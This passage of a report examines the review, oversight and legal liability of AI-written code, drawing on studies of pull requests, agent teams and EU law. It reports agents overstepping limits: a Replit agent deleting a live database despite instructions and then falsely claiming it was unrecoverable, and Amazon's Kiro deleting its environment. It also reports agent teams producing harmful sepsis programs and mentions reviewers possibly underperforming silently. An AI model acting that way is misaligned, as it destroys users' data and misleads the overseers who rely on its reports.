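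Very few existing systems have a specification to prove their code against, but for some properties this doesn't matter much. Nobody wants a library to crash or misuse memory, so the same kind of specification worked for all 123 of Anthropic's libraries. Other programs implement a published standard, which can serve as the specification. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the standard for the zlib format.

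When a program is rewritten, the old version can serve as the specification, and a proof can show that the new version behaves the same way. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a translation of all 1,276 statements in a textbook from Rocq to Lean. The researchers defined once what counts as a correct translation and had the checker apply that definition to every statement. The work took about two person-days, compared with the company's estimate of 2.75 person-years by hand. Such a proof for Bun's rewrite would have caught the lowered limit on file names that its tests missed. But it would be far harder to produce than the proofs for the textbook, because Bun interacts with the operating system and the network, and someone would first have to describe precisely how those behave. The new program would also have to reproduce the old one's bugs, including any that nobody had noticed.

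## Reviewing generated code and deciding who answers for it

Program synthesis seems to make human oversight easier because it produces source code, which people can read and correct, unlike the weights of a neural network. They can check the code without understanding the model that wrote it.

Reading the generated code works well for DeepCoder because its programs are short. A 2006 study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, published by the software company SmartBear, recommended reading at most 300 to 500 lines an hour. At 500 lines an hour, a five-line program takes 36 seconds. Reading can still miss flaws in a program that short, as the gardener's program in the DeepCoder paper contains a line that does nothing.

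The Bun rewrite turned about 535,000 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. If the Rust version is about as long, one person reading 500 lines an hour would need about 1,070 hours, or almost 27 working weeks. To keep up with the agents, 13 people would have to read for eight hours a day, but the Cisco study advised against reviewing for more than about 90 minutes at a time.

Source code is still easier to oversee than weights, because people can choose which parts to read and can trace a failure to the lines that caused it. A proof can also replace some of the reading. But for large projects, we can no longer assume that someone has read the code.

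### More changes than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it becomes part of the software. The company reached its goal ten months later, when it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

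The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. These figures imply that the number of pull requests without any human review grew roughly ninefold.

The remaining human reviews were also less likely to include comments, as the share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers may have read some of these carefully.

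He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. For example, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. But they had no data on defects or outages, and the revert rate doesn't reflect bugs that nobody has noticed.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied 37,623 pull requests in public projects from December 2024 to July 2025 and checked how often projects reverted the merged ones within 90 days.

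| Author | Median lines changed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| People | 52 | 11.5% |
| OpenAI Codex | 63 | 6.1% |
| Devin | 61 | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 76 | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 96 | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 495 | 10.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance could easily explain. Users also choose which jobs to give each agent, so the rates reflect the tasks as well as the code. These agents are more than a year old, but the results are evidence against the idea that projects generally have to undo agents' work more often than people's.

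At 500 lines an hour, a reviewer needs an hour to read the median Claude Code change and about six minutes to read the median human one. Claude Code's changes also waited longest for a first human review, a median of 12.6 hours, compared with one to four hours for the other agents.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) quotes more alarming-sounding figures from a 2025 report by Faros AI, a company that sells software tools. The report covered more than 10,000 developers and found that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, while review time rose by 91% and bug counts by 9%. Because merged changes nearly doubled, these figures imply fewer bugs per change.

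*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to identify AI-written code in 1,000 leading GitHub projects and in more than 7,000 changes linked to known security flaws. Where review was shallow, defects introduced by AI lasted longer and spread to more files and projects. Shallow review seems to contribute to this, but it may not explain the whole difference, because projects with shallow review may also be careless in other ways.

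Outages are harder to attribute. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that part of Amazon's cloud service had failed for 13 hours the previous December, after the company's coding agent, Kiro, deleted the environment it was working on in order to recreate it. Amazon blamed human error in setting up access permissions. Cases like this don't show whether AI-written changes cause outages more often than human-written ones.

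### How well people and models find mistakes

Human reviewers often miss security flaws. In 2013, Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better. AI review can therefore be useful even if it misses some flaws too.

Models are good at finding familiar kinds of mistakes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes experiments with small Python functions, each with one planted bug. Claude found all five textbook bugs in every run, including a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. Results were much less consistent when recognising the bug required specialist knowledge. One function used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, and in all five runs the AI reviewer raised a different issue and declared the function correct.

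Four models from three families then reviewed five bugs of this harder kind, and their detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. With only five functions per experiment, these rates are imprecise. A plausible reason for the failures is that the code shows which method the programmer used but not which method the business needs. A human reviewer without that information could miss the mistake too.

Small experiments can also make one AI reviewer look better than another by chance. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared four review procedures on eight cases with planted defects, running each procedure three times per case. One procedure found the defect in 22 of 24 runs and another in 14, which looks significant (p = 0.017). But runs on the same case tend to succeed or fail together, so 24 runs on eight cases provide less evidence than runs on 24 separate cases. After Kwon corrected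 for this, none of the comparisons was significant.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace mandatory human review. According to the paper, agents can find defects, enforce a consistent style and spread knowledge about the code more cheaply than people can. It also argues that when people must approve more code than they can read, their approval only appears to provide assurance. The silent approvals at He and colleagues' company support this second point.

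The evidence that agents are good enough to review code is weaker. The paper cites their success on more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but that benchmark's tests accept some wrong fixes, and fixing a bug is different from noticing one in someone else's work. A reviewing model may also make the same wrong assumption about what the user wants as the model that wrote the code, or it may do worse work than it could without saying so.

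AI review doesn't necessarily get changes accepted faster. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026), pull requests that bots wrote and Copilot reviewed were 21.5% less likely to be merged at any given time than pull requests Copilot had not reviewed. The bots' changes may have been worse, so the comparison doesn't show that Copilot's reviews caused the delay.

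He and his colleagues recommend that companies compromise by deciding in advance which changes can skip human review and keeping track of the code that nobody reads. This would let people spend their limited time where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Why teams of agents check less

Adding agents to a project doesn't automatically add checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running the same model. In each team, a manager divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder.

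One job was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to treat at least 27 people. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be

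(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The two goals were therefore incompatible, and the agents had to decide how much of each to give up. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and at most about 5 for two less capable models.

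More capable models don't always have larger gaps, though. In a second job, the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview's gap there was 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also act. In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the complete program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they did. When the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

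Each coder's behaviour was fairly sensible, because developers train agents to follow instructions closely and an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage. But if every coder works only on its own part, nobody checks the whole program.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the instructions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat was also unreliable. The best results came from combining two measures:

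- The manager named one coder as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file.
- The manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

The first measure made the agents test more and fix more of what they found. The second hardly changed how much they tested, but seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. All the models in the study were versions of Claude, and few real projects have goals that conflict so sharply, so the gap may be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

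### Whether programmers still learn to read code

Reviewing code takes skills that programmers have traditionally learned by writing and debugging it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still acquire these skills when they use AI. In their randomised trial, 52 mostly junior engineers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library and then took a quiz about it.

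Anthropic, which published the study, reports that the group with AI assistance averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The largest difference was on debugging questions. The AI group finished slightly faster, but the difference could be due to chance. InfoQ (2026) adds that participants who asked the AI conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked conceptual questions may already have been more interested in learning.

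Agents can also leave people with a poor understanding of their own programs. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 students built a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half used an agent that edited their code, and the others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent met more of the game's requirements but did much worse on questions about their own code.

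Both groups then had to add features without the agent. The agent group did slightly better, but only because they started with better programs. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

How students reviewed the agent's changes also seemed to matter. Those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically by sending the next request. But the file-by-file group had also scored higher on a programming quiz at the start, 71% compared with 60%, which may explain part of the difference.

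*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports an experiment with 55 students, in which those with AI scored 89% on the programming tasks and those without it scored 69%. Immediately afterwards, only 48% of the AI group could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 85% of the others. Programmers don't need to remember exact lines, but the gap suggests that many of the students with AI paid little attention to the code they submitted.

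Asking an AI to explain existing code may not help much either. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), AI assistance did not improve participants' understanding of the code they read. Participants reacted 11.2% slower with AI in a test of mental workload, although their own ratings of the effort did not differ significantly.

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026), however, found no measurable harm to learning on average. It combined ten studies of programming students, with 1,069 participants. Students who had used AI during the course did much better than other students in exams that allowed it, by 0.76 standard deviations. In exams that barred AI, they did about as well as the others (a difference of −0.06, well within the margin of error). Good marks earned with AI are therefore poor evidence of learning.

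Most of this evidence comes from students and beginners using older models, so it can't show what happens to experienced programmers who spend years mainly supervising agents.

### Labels and project rules

Labels on AI-written changes can help reviewers decide what to read closely and help companies follow their own rules on AI. After a change in March 2026, Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began adding the line "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to developers' commits (the saved changes in a project's history). TechRadar's *'That is unacceptable in a professional development workflow'* reports that VS Code added the line even when the developer had not used Copilot.

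The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits* adds that the label appeared even for people who had turned off the AI features, and that the commit window did not show it. Developers worried that a false label could cause copyright problems or trouble with employers that restrict AI. Dmitriy Vasyura, the Microsoft developer behind the change, admitted the mistake, and from version 1.119 the editor adds the label only if the user chooses it.

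If labeling is optional, some AI-written changes will go unlabeled. Both kinds of error also affect research, because He and colleagues used the company's own labels to compare AI-written pull requests with others.

Some open-source projects have banned generated code. Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024 because of concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, followed in 2025. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and its maintainers considered it unclear how anyone could certify that for a model's output.

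The Linux kernel project instead allows AI assistance but asks contributors to name the tool they used. A person must review the change, sign off on it and take responsibility for it. Bans are hard to enforce because generated code can look just like human code, but they give maintainers a simple reason to reject an obviously generated change without spending an hour reviewing it.

### Who is liable when software does damage

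In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told the agent not to make any more changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company said it would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

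Limiting the agent's access would have prevented the data loss, but code review would not have, because the agent acted on the database directly instead of proposing a change for someone to approve. If the loss had been permanent, Lemkin would also have had to work out who should pay for it.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers some cases of this kind and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have excluded that day, to "after 8 December". Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the rules into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

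The directive explicitly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that its introduction says developers of AI systems should be treated as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers only certain kinds of damage to individuals:

| What defective software does | Covered? |
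|---|---|
| Injures a patient | Yes |
| Deletes someone's family photos | Yes |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data are for professional use |
| Loses someone's savings in a bad trade, with no other damage | No |

The directive would therefore not have covered Lemkin's database even if it had already applied. As an example of the last case, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Other national laws may still provide a remedy for these losses.

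A company that sells an application is its manufacturer, whether its employees or an agent wrote the code. So is a company that puts its own brand on someone else's product. If an agent itself deletes a user's photos, the company that sells the agent could be liable. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such code into a commercial product is responsible for damage the code causes.

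A manufacturer probably can't defend itself by saying that it didn't read the code. It can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but showing that its own reviewers had no time to look doesn't prove that. It also can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records of how they tested and reviewed their software. If the injured person has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the person shows that one is likely but the technical complexity of the case makes it excessively difficult to prove.

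The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament was divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back. The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay. Centre-right members said that the EU's AI Act was enough. The revised Product Liability Directive already treats software much like the charger when it causes injuries or damages private property. A business that loses its database will still have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law.
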